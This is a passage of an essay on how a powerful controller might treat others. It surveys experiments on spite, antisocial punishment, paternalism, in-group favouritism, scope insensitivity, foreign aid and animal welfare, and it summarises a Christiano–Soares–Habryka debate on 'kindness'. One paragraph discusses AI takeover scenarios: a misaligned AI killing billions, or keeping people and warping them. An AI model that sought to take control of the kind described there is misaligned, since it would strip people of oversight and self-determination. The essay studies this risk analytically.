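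In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove every ordinary reason for destroying another person's money. In their "joy-of-destruction" game, two players each receive some money and decide how much of the other's to destroy. They make no profit by destroying it, and they have no wrong to punish or inequality to reduce. When random losses could hide their choices, players destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of decisions. When each could see what the other had done, the destruction soon died out, which Abbink and Sadrieh attribute to fear of retaliation.

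They take the hidden destruction as a sign of pleasure in being nasty. This may be too strong, because people may read the available choices as a hint about what to do, as List's players seem to have done. A player who can only destroy money or leave it alone may destroy some because doing nothing is dull. The effect of visibility is harder to dismiss. If fear of retaliation stopped people from destroying money openly, it would not stop a controller, since nobody can retaliate against her.

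People may also be nastier when they feel less responsible for the result. Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, ran a one-round version in which players had to pay to destroy each other's money. Players destroyed more when chance might have wiped out the other's money anyway. A controller who acts through a long chain of officials or machines might find it similarly easy to feel that she isn't the one doing the harm.

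Ill will also varies widely from place to place. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), 1,120 students in 16 cities played a game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each player earned the most by contributing nothing. After seeing the contributions, players could pay one token to take three away from another member.

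In every city, players directed some of this punishment at people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Herrmann and colleagues call this *antisocial punishment*. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, and most common in cities such as Muscat and Athens, where some players punished generous people about as harshly as freeloaders. Groups cooperated less in cities where it was common. The average contribution ranged from 29 per cent of a player's tokens in the least cooperative city to 90 per cent in the most cooperative.

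Revenge explains part of the antisocial punishment, because people who had lost tokens to punishment in one round did more of it in the next. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion. The students were of similar ages and backgrounds, so the differences probably come more from the societies they grew up in than from a fixed level of human malice. Changing a society could therefore reduce ill will, but a controller's subjects would still have to live with any grudges she had already formed.

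### Suffering as justice

Players also punished freeloaders, and how harshly they did so varied much less between cities. Most people would call punishing them fair, and it can be useful, since freeloaders often contributed more after losing tokens. But many people want wrongdoers to suffer even when it helps no one else. Someone who learns that a war criminal is living happily on a remote island may feel that the world would be better if he were miserable, even though he can't hurt anyone again.

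Wanting a murderer to suffer gives his welfare negative weight, just as spite does. But a person who wants this usually thinks she is right to, whereas Fred, in Yudkowsky's example, disapproved of his own hatred. More self-control would help her carry out the wish, and more knowledge would change her mind only if she had a fact wrong, for example if she blamed the wrong man.

The danger of retribution depends on how much suffering a controller thinks each wrong deserves and on what she counts as a wrong. If she wants criminals to suffer as much as they made others suffer, her punishments have a limit, and people who have hurt nobody are safe. If she believes that unbelievers deserve eternal torment, there may be no limit, and billions of harmless people are in danger even though she considers herself just.

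### Whether hatred grows with resources

In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka admits that some rulers might torture their enemies forever, but he thinks the good they did would outweigh it. He argues that hatred is directed at particular people. A ruler who hates Bob and thousands of others can keep them on "old earth" and torment them there. To use more resources on hatred, he would have to create new people to torture, such as trillions of copies of Bob, and Habryka thinks few people who hate Bob would want that. But a ruler who wants a world full of flourishing beings can use all the resources there are to create it.

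Suppose a ruler spends $1 million a year on tormenting each of 10,000 enemies. This costs $10 billion a year, or 0.01 per cent of an annual output of $100 trillion. If output grows a millionfold and he has no new enemies, the torment takes up a hundred-millionth of 1 per cent of output, and the rest can go to good things. Habryka's argument is strong if hatred works like this and the ruler does spend the rest on good things.

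However, Habryka is comparing whole futures, mainly with a future that contains nothing of value. Bob gains nothing when the ruler's descendants settle another galaxy. Everyone alive today is like Bob, because they are a fixed group and a ruler could hurt them all with a small share of the future's resources. A ruler who hates a nation of a hundred million people could make every one of them miserable in a future that Habryka would still count as good.

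Thane Ruthenis, who replied to Habryka, doubts that hatred of particular people is the main problem. He thinks many people enjoy having power over others and especially enjoy terrorising them, and others like having a group that they are allowed to treat cruelly. Such a person would build a world for the sake of the suffering in it. Habryka answered that this desire probably wouldn't grow with resources, and that minds designed to be terrorised probably wouldn't suffer, just as the ideal source of meat would be a mass of growing cells with no cow attached. But his second point applies only to minds that a ruler makes from scratch. People who already exist can suffer, and a ruler who wants someone to terrorise could start with them.

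Another reply suggested that a sadist wants only the feeling of power, so a machine could give him an even stronger feeling without a victim. The students in the bug experiment did get pleasure from a fake killing, although they thought it was real. The machine might satisfy someone who enjoys cruelty as others enjoy films, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who hates Bob and wants him in pain because, as Butler saw, revenge aims at another person's misery, not at a feeling of one's own. Habryka rejected the suggestion too, since the same reasoning would turn almost any wish into a wish for the pleasure of having it fulfilled.

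Kaj Sotala described someone whose obsessive hatred of Bob keeps growing, so that no amount of pain is enough. Once Bob is suffering as much as possible, the hater can only hurt him further by making more Bobs. Habryka thought most people would recognise this as a compulsion and want to be rid of it. Sotala replied that the hater might see that letting go of the urge would spare Bob, and deliberately keep it for that reason. Someone else argued that people who love torture would explore new forms of it as others explore art, and that this wish has no reason to grow less than other human wishes. Habryka agreed that this would be much worse, but he thinks such people are extremely rare, and put the chance that Putin is one of them at about 3 per cent.

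The same doubt applies to people who think a just world contains punishment. Habryka expects that nearly anyone who knew all the facts would stop believing in hell. Ruthenis answered that a believer may have come to want hell for its own sake, as part of justice, and would still want it after losing his faith in God. If so, each new generation could include new sinners, and the amount of punishment would grow with the population.

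Ruthenis's best objection is that a selfish ruler may not care whether a trillion more people exist. He might store most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life, and keep a small court whose members live and die as he pleases. His kindness would then reach about as many people as his cruelty, so it would have no advantage from growth. Habryka replied that most people want children and want their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the cosmos. That may well be true, but the argument then depends on how a ruler feels about his descendants, and it doesn't help the people at his court.

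### A guess at the numbers

In a related online discussion, one participant guessed that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy once they are under no pressure. He thought the chance that an all-powerful ruler would be like this might be about 10 per cent, because people without empathy seek power more than others do. Another participant guessed that 5 to 50 per cent of people value the suffering of others for its own sake, and a third thought that fewer than 5 per cent would, after reflection, want suffering on a large scale. None of them based these numbers on measurements.

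The 1 per cent is close to the PCL-R figure of 1.2 per cent, but the two figures describe different things. Psychopathy is mostly a lack of sympathy, so many psychopaths may not be very sadistic, and some sadists aren't psychopaths. Buckels and colleagues didn't estimate how common sadists are.

For the share to rise from 1 to 10 per cent, people with more sadism than empathy would have to be about eleven times as likely as others to reach the top. The nearest comparison in the data from Sanz-García and colleagues is between community samples (1.9 per cent) and workplaces (12.9 per cent), which implies a factor of seven to eight. This makes the guess look reasonable, but the workplace figure comes from only 668 people, including purchasing staff and advertising agency employees, and nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of rulers.

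Even if the 10 per cent figure is correct, how much to worry also depends on how bad a cruel ruler's future would be. If the other 90 per cent of rulers would all create equally good futures, the gamble is bad only if a cruel ruler's future would be more than nine times as bad as a kind ruler's would be good. One of Habryka's critics would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physically possible, so for him even a 1 per cent risk would be far too high.

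Subtracting sadism from empathy also doesn't account for whom each feeling is directed at. A ruler who loves her own people and wants a neighbouring nation to suffer could have far more empathy than sadism overall, which would put her among the 90 per cent without making the neighbouring nation any safer.

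## Whether people want what others prefer or what they think good for them

A controller who wishes everyone well can still make them miserable if what she wants for them isn't what they want. Suppose forty thousand people live on a cold stretch of coast belonging to the woman with the farms. They fish from small boats, speak a language nobody else knows, and refuse machines and most medicine. A few drown every winter, and many of their children die young. They have seen how people live in her cities and prefer to stay as they are. The woman is fond of them, but she thinks they live badly, and they can't stop her from changing how they live.

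If she cares about their *preferences*, she leaves them the coast, keeps her machines out of their waters and sends a doctor when someone asks for one. If she cares about their *welfare*, or how well their lives go by her standard of what is good for a person, she weighs the drownings and dead children against the misery of moving, and may well put the villagers in warm houses near a hospital. If she cares about an *ideal* of what people should be, such as learned, curious and independent, she sends the children to her schools and considers it a success if the grandchildren can't speak the old language and don't miss it.

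She might spend the same amount on the villagers in all three cases, so knowing how much she cares doesn't tell them what she will do. It would help them more to know what could change her mind. If she cares about their welfare, she will leave them alone once the winters turn mild and the children stop dying. If she cares about their preferences, she will leave them alone when they ask her to. If she is attached to an ideal, neither their welfare nor their requests will make much difference.

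The claim that ordinary human care protects people without control depends on the person in control caring about their preferences. But paternalism isn't worse for everyone it affects. The villagers who refuse medicine are mostly adults refusing it on behalf of their children, and a girl who would have died of measles at four might later be very glad that somebody overruled her parents.

### Christiano and Soares on kindness

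In the comments on Nate Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares and Paul Christiano debated what people care about. A later post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, reprints most of the exchange, including Oliver Habryka's part.

Christiano claims that humans care a little whether weak or powerless agents who already exist get what they themselves want. He calls this *kindness*, using the word more narrowly than usual. If people only liked the look of cows, for example, an improved cow-shaped object might suit them better. He thinks people also care, slightly, that actual cows get what cows want, and try not to do things the cows would find crazy and perverse if they understood them. People kill cows to achieve something else, but they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He concludes that humans would collectively spend much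 more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist.

He is discussing kindness so slight that an agent would make a trivial effort for others but not a big sacrifice, and he sets spite aside. He suggests measuring it either by the share of resources the agent would spend on helping the weak or by the weight of that part of its preferences relative to the rest. These measures can differ enormously, since in the allocation model the same tiny weight can leave others nearly everything or almost nothing, depending on γ.

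A millionth of today's annual output of $100 trillion is $100 million, or $2,500 a year for each of the forty thousand villagers. That would be plenty for people who mostly want her to stay away. Christiano also discusses a trillionth, which would leave all the villagers to share $100 a year. A trillionth could protect them only if the economy became vastly larger.

Soares doubts that humans are kind in this sense, which he calls *pseudokindness* because he thinks the usual word has too many other associations. He might pay $5 to have the preferences of all the fish in the world satisfied, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that ended with the fish rising to a higher state and learning the meaning of friendship. He also guesses that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than fulfil their desires or leave them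 to mature.

This is the villagers' problem with the schools, and it undermines the hope that people will surely get anything that would take almost none of the controller's resources. Soares points out that the obvious reason someone would spend nothing on a thing, even if it would take only a millionth of their resources, is that they like a close alternative better. Suppose the woman has set aside $100 million for the villagers because she really cares about them. If she likes the schools better than the fishing grounds, she will spend all of it on the schools.

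Being richer doesn't let her do both, because the villagers can't keep their way of life while she educates their children out of it. Soares considers the reply that, if it took very few resources, humans might copy the alien civilisation, fulfil one copy's desires and teach friendship to the other, but he is sceptical. Copying would also do little for whichever copy wanted the other treatment.

Soares's other objection is that "satisfying preferences" can mean many things. Someone might simply grant people's wishes, but then only the most careful and conscientious people would make wishes that left them alive and well. Or someone might go by what people say, by what their behaviour suggests, or by what they would want after thinking for a long time. Soares asks what a being that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would do, and whether it would let the baby grow up. The villagers' preferences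 are easier to work out than a baby's, but a fisherman may say he hates engines and still borrow one whenever the wind drops, and his daughter may want to leave but have told nobody.

Christiano thinks this makes caring about others sound much more delicate than it is. He says that normal people try something else if the creatures they are trying to help really dislike the help. He allows that some unreflective utilitarians might help people in a way that most of the recipients would consider as bad as being murdered, but he thinks most helpers would ask first. He imagines a weaker species that is waiting for humans to arrive, can communicate clearly, and has preferences about as coherent as human ones. The humans have no reason to kill these creatures. One creature hopes that the humans care a tiny bit and will let its species carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another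 is sure that the humans will have strong opinions about the creatures' society and transform it into something as bad as death. Christiano finds this second prediction implausible, because respecting someone's preferences usually involves ideas like autonomy and self-determination.

Soares answered that he was imagining creatures whose preferences aren't very consistent, not creatures who hated the help. They approve of each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. The villagers might ask for a radio, then engines, then a winter school, and sixty years later nothing would remain of the life they had once refused to give up. He also thinks it is easy to wreck people by giving them power before wisdom. He says many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some might commit to them permanently if they could.

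Another commenter asked why the worst case wouldn't be leaving the aliens alone. Someone afraid of ruining them could choose not to give them any power or wisdom. Someone who cares about an alien's preferences can also care about how the alien would like to change those preferences. This is a good reply for the villagers, who have fish and boats. But most people in the woman's world eat from her farms, and every way of feeding them affects how they live.

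Christiano and Soares were partly answering different questions. Christiano asked whether human helpers would bring about something the recipients thought was as bad as death, and Soares asked whether things would go well by the recipients' own considered standards. Both could be right about the woman on the coast. She would probably talk to the villagers and not destroy them, but that doesn't make it likely that their great-grandchildren will fish.

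Christiano's claim that people try something else when recipients hate the help is also too confident about history. Canada ran residential schools for Indigenous children for about a century, though many parents bitterly opposed them. Officials had motives other than helping the children, so this isn't a clean test of kindness. But some of the people who ran the schools sincerely believed they were doing good, and the parents' objections didn't stop them.

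The exchange began as an argument about AI. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, but he objected to near-certainty that it would kill everyone, because the only kind of intelligent mind anyone has observed has some kindness. Soares replied that the human way of caring is one of a great many possible ways, so an AI would probably have a different one. By the end, Soares had come to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI might keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

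### Replacing people with better ones

Christiano's kindness extends only to agents who already exist. Habryka doubts that this restriction would survive much thought. He thinks he would probably end up giving no special consideration to whoever happened to be alive in 2022 over other beings who could have been alive and seem better to him.

The woman could then achieve her ideal without the villagers. If she wants the coast to be full of learned, curious and independent people, she can teach the villagers, which is slow and may fail, or she can let them die out and settle the coast with people who already have those qualities. Someone who cares about the villagers' welfare can't achieve that aim by replacing them, because the settlers' good lives would not benefit the villagers.

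Christiano took Habryka to be predicting that humans who thought for long enough would want to destroy existing agents and replace them with something better. Habryka said this wasn't quite his view. He expects the idea of kindness to stop making sense in some chaotic way that depends on where a person starts, much as the idea of a continuous stream of consciousness might once people can copy themselves and edit their memories. This may happen in thousands or millions of ways, and ceasing to favour the living is only one of them. He also doubts that "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences" will still seem like sensible categories to someone who understands the world much better. He compared Christiano's position to that of a pre-modern person who finds it strange that future people would do nothing for the gods in the sky.

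If a controller decides that "existing agent" is a confused idea, the villagers still exist and still want to live, whereas there were no sky gods to be harmed when people stopped believing in them. Her new concept may be better than the old one, but the villagers have much more at stake in the change than she does.

Christiano doesn't believe that humans would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing agents if they had time to reflect. He thinks utilitarians are typically impartial between creatures who exist and creatures who don't, but that very few other people are. Refusing to spare even a trillionth of one's resources for existing creatures also seems to him a utilitarian trait. Habryka rejected this description because he imagined that people would come to see replacing existing agents as the kinder choice, not that they would sacrifice kindness to some other goal.

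Another participant thought consent made the difference. He thought he might, on reflection, prefer that the resources keeping him alive go to something better, and he would accept that. But he expected most people to keep protecting anyone who wanted to live. This seems the more natural guess about ordinary people, who can believe the world would be better with different inhabitants without wanting to get rid of the current ones.

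People's attitudes are less reassuring when a group could disappear without anyone being killed. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* hates factory farming and would spend a large fraction of his resources to end it. He likes chickens and wishes them well, yet he wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. A controller could feel the same way about the villagers. She might treat each of them generously, quietly discourage them from having children, and be content when the last one died at ninety. If the villagers most wanted their people to continue, she would have denied them that despite her generosity.

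Habryka later predicted that rulers would fill the future with flourishing beings. That is consistent with his doubts here, because the villagers could get nothing even if the prediction is correct.

### Kindness to someone with strange goals

So far the villagers have wanted things that are easy to sympathise with. It is less clear what a benevolent person owes to an agent whose goals mean nothing to her. The usual example is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, and values comfort, company or a long life only as a means to more paperclips. The woman could give it a warm house, which is something she values herself, but being kind in Christiano's sense would mean giving it steel to make paperclips with.

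Few people would mind making a few boxes of paperclips for an agent that wanted them, especially if they imagined it longing for more. They would probably mind if there were ten billion such agents and counting everyone's preferences equally meant turning the farms into paperclip factories. Many would also lose their sympathy if they learned that the agent was a sort of automated factory with no feelings, even though its goal would be the same. Their sympathy apparently didn't depend only on the fact that the agent wanted something.

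Cruel wishes are a harder problem because, if the woman counts every preference, enough people who hate a man can outweigh his own preferences, as in the allocation model. She can, and surely should, refuse to count cruel wishes, but then she is deciding which wishes deserve to count, and the villagers' wishes count only if she approves of them.

A benevolent controller therefore has a bad option at each extreme. If she helps people according to her own view of what is good for them, she imposes her will on them, even when they would rather have her help than nothing. If she has no such view, she has to serve whatever goals exist. Someone who believes in objective facts about what is good for people can justify overruling the villagers by those facts, and not merely by the woman's opinion, while someone who doesn't has to admit that her taste prevails over theirs because she owns the coast.

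A sensible compromise is for the woman to give great weight to what others want, particularly when they already share the world with her, and to refuse only in extreme cases. This would work fairly well among human beings, since nearly all of them want food, health and safety for their children, and hardly any want the world turned into paperclips. But she would still decide which cases are extreme, and she may honestly think that letting children die of measles is one of them.

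Even a controller who accepts all of the villagers' wishes could satisfy them in a way the villagers would hate. With good enough medicine, she could drug their water to make them love warm houses and hospitals, then move them inland, and they would have everything they wanted. Christiano's definition doesn't clearly forbid this, although his remark about not doing things that the cows would find perverse suggests that he would.

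One proposal that does forbid giving the villagers the drug is to care about the same things that others care about, on their behalf and for their reasons. The villagers want the coast and the boats, not the feeling of a satisfied preference, so the drug gives them nothing they asked for. Similarly, if a mother and child are miserable because they are apart, the kind thing is to reunite them, since a sedative would leave them apart.

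This proposal applies to whatever people want for its own sake, so it allows a helper to correct mistakes about means, such as Fred's request for the wrong box. It also covers more than desires. If an old man in the village morally disapproves of engines, his disapproval counts even if he would enjoy the ride. But the proposal doesn't say what to do when people's concerns conflict, and taking on everybody's concerns means taking on their hatreds too. It requires more imagination than most people show towards their own relatives, so it is better as an account of what the villagers should hope for than as a description of how people care.

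### Experiments on choosing for others

Most experiments on altruism can't distinguish care for people's preferences from care for their welfare, because they use situations in which what people want is also good for them. Elaine wanted the electric shocks to stop, and stopping them was good for her. A player in the dictator game who gives a stranger $3 might want the stranger to have whatever he likes, or might assume he will spend it sensibly.

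Letting givers choose between cash and goods would be more informative, since money lets recipients follow their own preferences far more than goods do. Someone may give goods without being paternalistic, for example because they can get something the recipient can't buy. But someone who would give a homeless man $20 worth of food and refuses to give him $20 in cash because he might buy beer cares more about his health than about what he wants.

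People can also be paternalistic when they give money. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020), 303 people in Cologne decided which options a later participant could choose from. Each option combined a payment that day with one six months later, and taking more money early meant getting less in total. One menu offered nothing now and €15 later, €3 now and €10 later, or €5 now and €1 later. The deciders could remove one or two of the three options, or keep all three.

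In earlier experiments, people may have removed someone else's options because they had no other way to express an opinion. In one, they could remove a healthy or an unhealthy lunch from another person's choices but couldn't offer advice. Ambuehl and colleagues avoided this problem by letting deciders write a message to the other person and put a warning beside any option. Deciders gained no money from restricting anyone. They also couldn't spare the other person the effort of resisting temptation, because that person ranked all three options without knowing which were available.

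Even so, they removed the least patient option 33 per cent of the time, the middle one 12 per cent and the most patient one 5 per cent. About 45 per cent of them consistently imposed some minimum level of patience, while 38 per cent never removed anything in the main rounds. The more money an option wasted, the more often they removed it.

The deciders mostly meant well. When they had removed an option, they said in 65 per cent of cases that the smaller set was better for the other person, and in about a quarter that it was worse. One explained that he "wanted to protect him from himself". Ambuehl and colleagues also let each decider raise or lower another participant's pay by €1 at no cost, and 86 per cent raised it. Those who raised it removed the least patient option as often as the whole group did. This suggests that being kinder to people doesn't make someone less willing to overrule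 them, which matters for anyone relying on a controller's kindness.

The deciders did pay attention to what others wanted. In some rounds, they knew whether the other person claimed to be patient or impatient, and whether that person was happy about it. On average, they allowed about 31 cents less in early payment to impatient people who regretted their choices than to impatient people who were content. Christiano would predict a difference in this direction, but it is small compared with the largest early payment on the menu, €5. Many deciders still took options away from people who said they were impatient and happy to be so.

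Ambuehl and colleagues also tested whether deciders only wanted to protect people from the lure of immediate cash. If so, they would have interfered less when all payments came at least a week later. They interfered at least as much, which suggests that they disapproved of impatience itself. More patient deciders also set limits that demanded more patience from others. This looks more like attachment to an ideal than concern for welfare, though a decider who thinks patience is good for everyone could have both motives.

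Deciders also wrongly assumed that other people's choices would resemble their own. As a result, patient and impatient deciders expected their limits to affect about the same number of people, though the patient ones had set stricter limits. The woman with the farms might make the same mistake. If she loves warm houses, she may think that only a few people prefer the coast, and be surprised by how many she has to move.

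The experiment is a mild case of paternalism. Deciders mostly steered people towards more money, and the sums were small. Someone who would remove another person's €5 option might never take anyone's home. The people affected also couldn't complain, so the experiment doesn't test Christiano's claim that helpers change course when recipients hate the help.

However, the deciders' choices did match their views on real policies that would affect only others. People who drank less were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction. A controller constantly sets rules for other people, and she can exempt herself from any she would find unpleasant.

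## Which others are cared about

A controller can be generous and careful to give people what they want, yet still do nothing for most of the people under her control. The woman with the farms might protect the fishing villages because she spent her childhood summers there, and never think about the people on the opposite shore.

A person's *moral circle* is the set of beings whose interests count for that person. Psychologists took the phrase from the philosopher Peter Singer, who treated every being as either inside the circle or outside it. *Moral expansiveness short form* describes a later measure that uses degrees of concern, from granting a being basic rights to accepting obligations towards it that come before almost everything else.

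Most adults rank others in roughly the same order. According to *The developmental origins of moral concern*, they care most about family, friends and members of their own group, less about outsiders, and less still about animals and the natural environment, and they give villains no moral standing. Chinese participants in the four studies in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* had a similar ranking. They cared most about family and close friends, then about fellow citizens and superiors, then about foreigners and stigmatised groups such as gay people, and they excluded murderers. A controller's subjects would mostly be strangers to her, and many would be foreigners.

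### Groups and how people spread their concern

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined experiments in which people could give something up to benefit a member of their own group or of another. People did more for their own group, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium difference. In dictator games and other situations where the players didn't depend on each other, the difference was only 0.19. If gifts follow a bell curve, a random gift to an insider would be larger than a random gift to an outsider about 55 per cent of the time. When each player's result depended on what the other did, the difference rose to 0.42, or about 62 per cent of the time.

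This is fairly good news for people under a controller, because she is in the dictator's position. Favouritism was also stronger when both players knew each other's group, which suggests that people favour insiders partly because they expect insiders to return the favour. According to the review *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, it remains unclear how much people care more about insiders' welfare and how much they expect insiders to behave better. A controller who needs nothing from anyone would have little reason to favour insiders for what they might do in return, but she could still care more about their welfare.

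Balliet and colleagues also found that people were favouring insiders rather than trying to harm outsiders. That would reassure outsiders who could feed themselves, but on the woman's land, anyone she passes over goes hungry.

People who care equally in total can still spread their concern differently. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) asked about 130 people to divide a fixed number of "moral units" among sixteen circles, from immediate family to all things in existence. People on the political left divided their units more evenly between humans and other beings, while people on the right gave more to humans. The same pattern appeared when participants described how they would ideally divide the units, so the difference wasn't just a failure to live up to their ideals.

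In a second version, about 260 people could hand out as many moral units as they liked. People on the left and right gave roughly the same total but spread it differently, though the correlation was weak (0.14). The samples weren't representative and participants gave up nothing by handing out units, so the study is better evidence of what people think they owe others than of what they would sacrifice. Still, it suggests that a foreigner could learn little about his prospects from knowing how caring a controller is.

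Suppose a woman weighs each compatriot 100 times as heavily as each foreigner. In the allocation model, how much richer she makes her compatriots depends on γ, which measures how fast extra resources lose their value. They are 100 times as rich as the foreigners if γ is 1, ten times as rich if γ is 2, and 10,000 times as rich if γ is 0.5. So Hume's limited generosity might leave distant people poorer than her friends but comfortable, or with almost nothing.

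### Whether more people get more concern

The allocation model did not specify whether a controller gives one weight to everybody combined or a separate weight to each person. Experiments on *scope insensitivity*, the tendency to value a problem without much regard to its size, come closest to testing this.

In *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023), participants said how much they would donate to help groups of different sizes. Four studies with 2,045 people in total produced no evidence that people offered more for larger groups. Asking first about one person and then about the whole group raised the amount offered, but the increase didn't grow with the size of the group.

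Donors have a good reason to ignore group size, so this result may not mean that they give everybody together a single weight, however many people there are. A student who can spare $5 does about as much good with it whether the appeal is for ten hungry children or ten thousand. A fifth study, with 537 people, used contingent valuation, which asks people what an outcome is worth to them instead of asking for donations. Their answers did depend on group size. The woman with the farms is dividing up the whole world's output, so her decision may be more like valuing an outcome than making a donation.

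Some psychologists make the stronger claim that compassion shrinks as the number of people in need grows. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) paid Swedish students 70 kronor to complete a survey and then let them donate some of it. The students gave an average of 24.5 kronor to help one hungry child, whose photograph and name they had seen, and 21.5 kronor to help two. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

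Other results point the opposite way. The nearly 1,200 participants in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* felt more compassion for a group of children than for a single child. Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, twice repeated an experiment in which people had offered about as much for one child as for twenty, and both times people offered more for twenty. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to reproduce a well-known 1997 result that saving lives seems less valuable when many more are at risk, and all three found the opposite.

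Concern therefore seems likely to grow with the number of people, but much more slowly than that number does. If so, neither version of the model is right, and a controller would give ten billion subjects more weight than a single fixed weight implies, but far less than ten billion separate weights would add up to.

### Foreign aid

Foreign aid lets rich people help distant strangers at little cost to themselves. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts aid from the mostly rich countries on its aid committee at $174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent of their combined national income. The same share of a $50,000 household income is $130 a year. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent.

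These figures give a rough idea of how much weight donors put on strangers. Suppose the average donor is fifty times as rich as the person who receives the aid, and that every dollar arrives. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth fifty times as much to the recipient as to the donor. A donor who stops giving at that point, because another dollar no longer seems worth it, gives the stranger about a fiftieth of the weight she gives herself. If γ is 2, the weight is 1/2,500. If she thinks half the money goes to waste, both weights double.

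Even the smallest of these is far more than a millionth. A controller who followed the same rule with all ten billion people would go on giving until each had a fiftieth of what she kept, and between them they would have nearly everything. But the rule assumes that donors would give proportionally more if there were more poor people, which is exactly what the donation experiments make doubtful. Governments also give aid for reasons of trade, security and migration, so not all of it reflects care. (On the other side, private charity doesn't appear in the figure at all.)

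Donor countries don't seem to give strangers' welfare a stable weight either. In 2024 they gave 0.34 per cent of their national income in aid. In 2025 their aid fell by 23.1 per cent, after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, though their economies grew. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent, which accounted for three quarters of the fall. Hardly anyone's feelings about foreigners can have changed that much in a year, but a change of government was enough to cause the cut. The OECD (2026) expects aid to fall by a further 5.8 per cent in 2026.

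The money also doesn't simply go to the poorest. Donors spent $23 billion of it on refugees inside their own countries. Including money from European Union institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion in direct aid, while all of the world's least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because $20.4 billion of Ukraine's total came through a loan scheme. But even without the loans, Ukraine, with at most forty million people, received over $600 per person. The least developed countries, with more than a billion people, received about $25 per person. Ukraine was at war and European donors were concerned for their own safety, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from sympathy.

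### Why animals count for less

People might value animals less because animals can't think or plan as well, or simply because they aren't human. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these explanations. They asked 250 Americans to imagine having enough medicine to save only one of two patients with a fatal disease. The patients were chimpanzees or humans with impaired mental abilities, at one of two mental levels. Those at the lower level had no self-awareness and little ability to communicate. Those at the higher level had some language, made basic plans for the future and had feelings such as grief. The researchers told participants that humans and chimpanzees at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all the patients could feel pain equally.

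When both patients were at the higher level, 78 per cent of participants favoured the human. When the human was at the lower level and the chimpanzee at the higher one, 66 per cent still favoured the human and about 14 per cent favoured the chimpanzee. In a second study, some of the imaginary chimpanzees had human or superhuman abilities. When the chimpanzee was more able than the human, 53 per cent favoured the human and 29 per cent favoured the chimpanzee.

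Mental ability did matter, but more for animals than for humans. In the first study, 48 per cent of participants preferred to save the more mentally able of two chimpanzees, compared with 32 per cent for the more mentally able of two humans. Caviola and colleagues conclude that species membership itself is the main reason people put humans first.

These choices show which lives people rank higher, but not by how much. Someone who values a chimpanzee's life at nine tenths of a human's would save the human, and so would someone who values it at a millionth. We also don't know how fixed the ranking is. Children put humans before animals less often than adults do, a difference that Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) studied in *Children prioritize humans*. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they suggest that people may learn from their culture to see humans as morally superior.

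People who think carefully don't necessarily give animals higher moral status. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that people thinking emotionally favoured likeable animals such as dogs. When people deliberated, they raised pigs relative to dogs and gave dogs, pigs, elephants and chimpanzees roughly equal moral status, but they still ranked all four below humans.

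### Farmed animals

Humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about ten for every person alive. Most are chickens. People decide when these animals are born, how much room they have and when they die. Although most people say they dislike cruelty to animals, these animals mostly live badly.

One reading is that sympathy fails whenever cruelty is profitable. Caged hens produce cheaper eggs than hens with space to walk around, and many people who would never hurt a hen buy the cheaper eggs. If a small saving outweighs their concern, that concern can't do much for anyone who depends on it.

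The other reading, which Christiano's remark about cows implies, is that people would act on their sympathy if cruelty saved them nothing. If machines could make the same egg for the same price without a hen, hardly anyone would insist on keeping hens in cages. A controller with advanced technology could presumably have such machines.

Greater wealth has not been enough to protect farm animals so far. People in rich countries became several times richer during the twentieth century, while their farms confined animals more closely. But a shopper who cares only slightly about animals has little reason to pay extra for a box of eggs, because doing so helps perhaps one hen. In 2018, about 63 per cent of California's voters approved a law that set minimum space for laying hens, breeding pigs and veal calves and banned the sale of products from animals kept in less space. Many of those voters must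 have been buying eggs from caged hens until then.

These voters resemble the rich citizen who won't send her own $100 abroad but supports a law that takes $100 from everyone like her. For what it costs each voter, a law helps far more hens than a purchase does. A controller's decisions are more like votes than purchases, because each one determines what happens to everyone. So people's supermarket purchases probably understate what they would do for animals if they were in control.

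They would not necessarily do very much. Switzerland is one of the richest countries in the world, but in 2022 about 63 per cent of its voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming over 25 years. The California law was modest, since it gave the animals more room but still let farmers kill them. And some people want the animal itself to suffer or die as part of what they enjoy. Bullfighting, for example, doesn't save anyone money, and its supporters would not accept a mechanical bull.

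I find the second reading more plausible for eggs,

 but it depends on the controller reaching a point where cruelty saves her nothing.

Someone whose project never loses value as it grows doesn't reach that point. However rich she becomes, she has a use for the land the villagers live on, just as a farmer always has a use for the space between cages.

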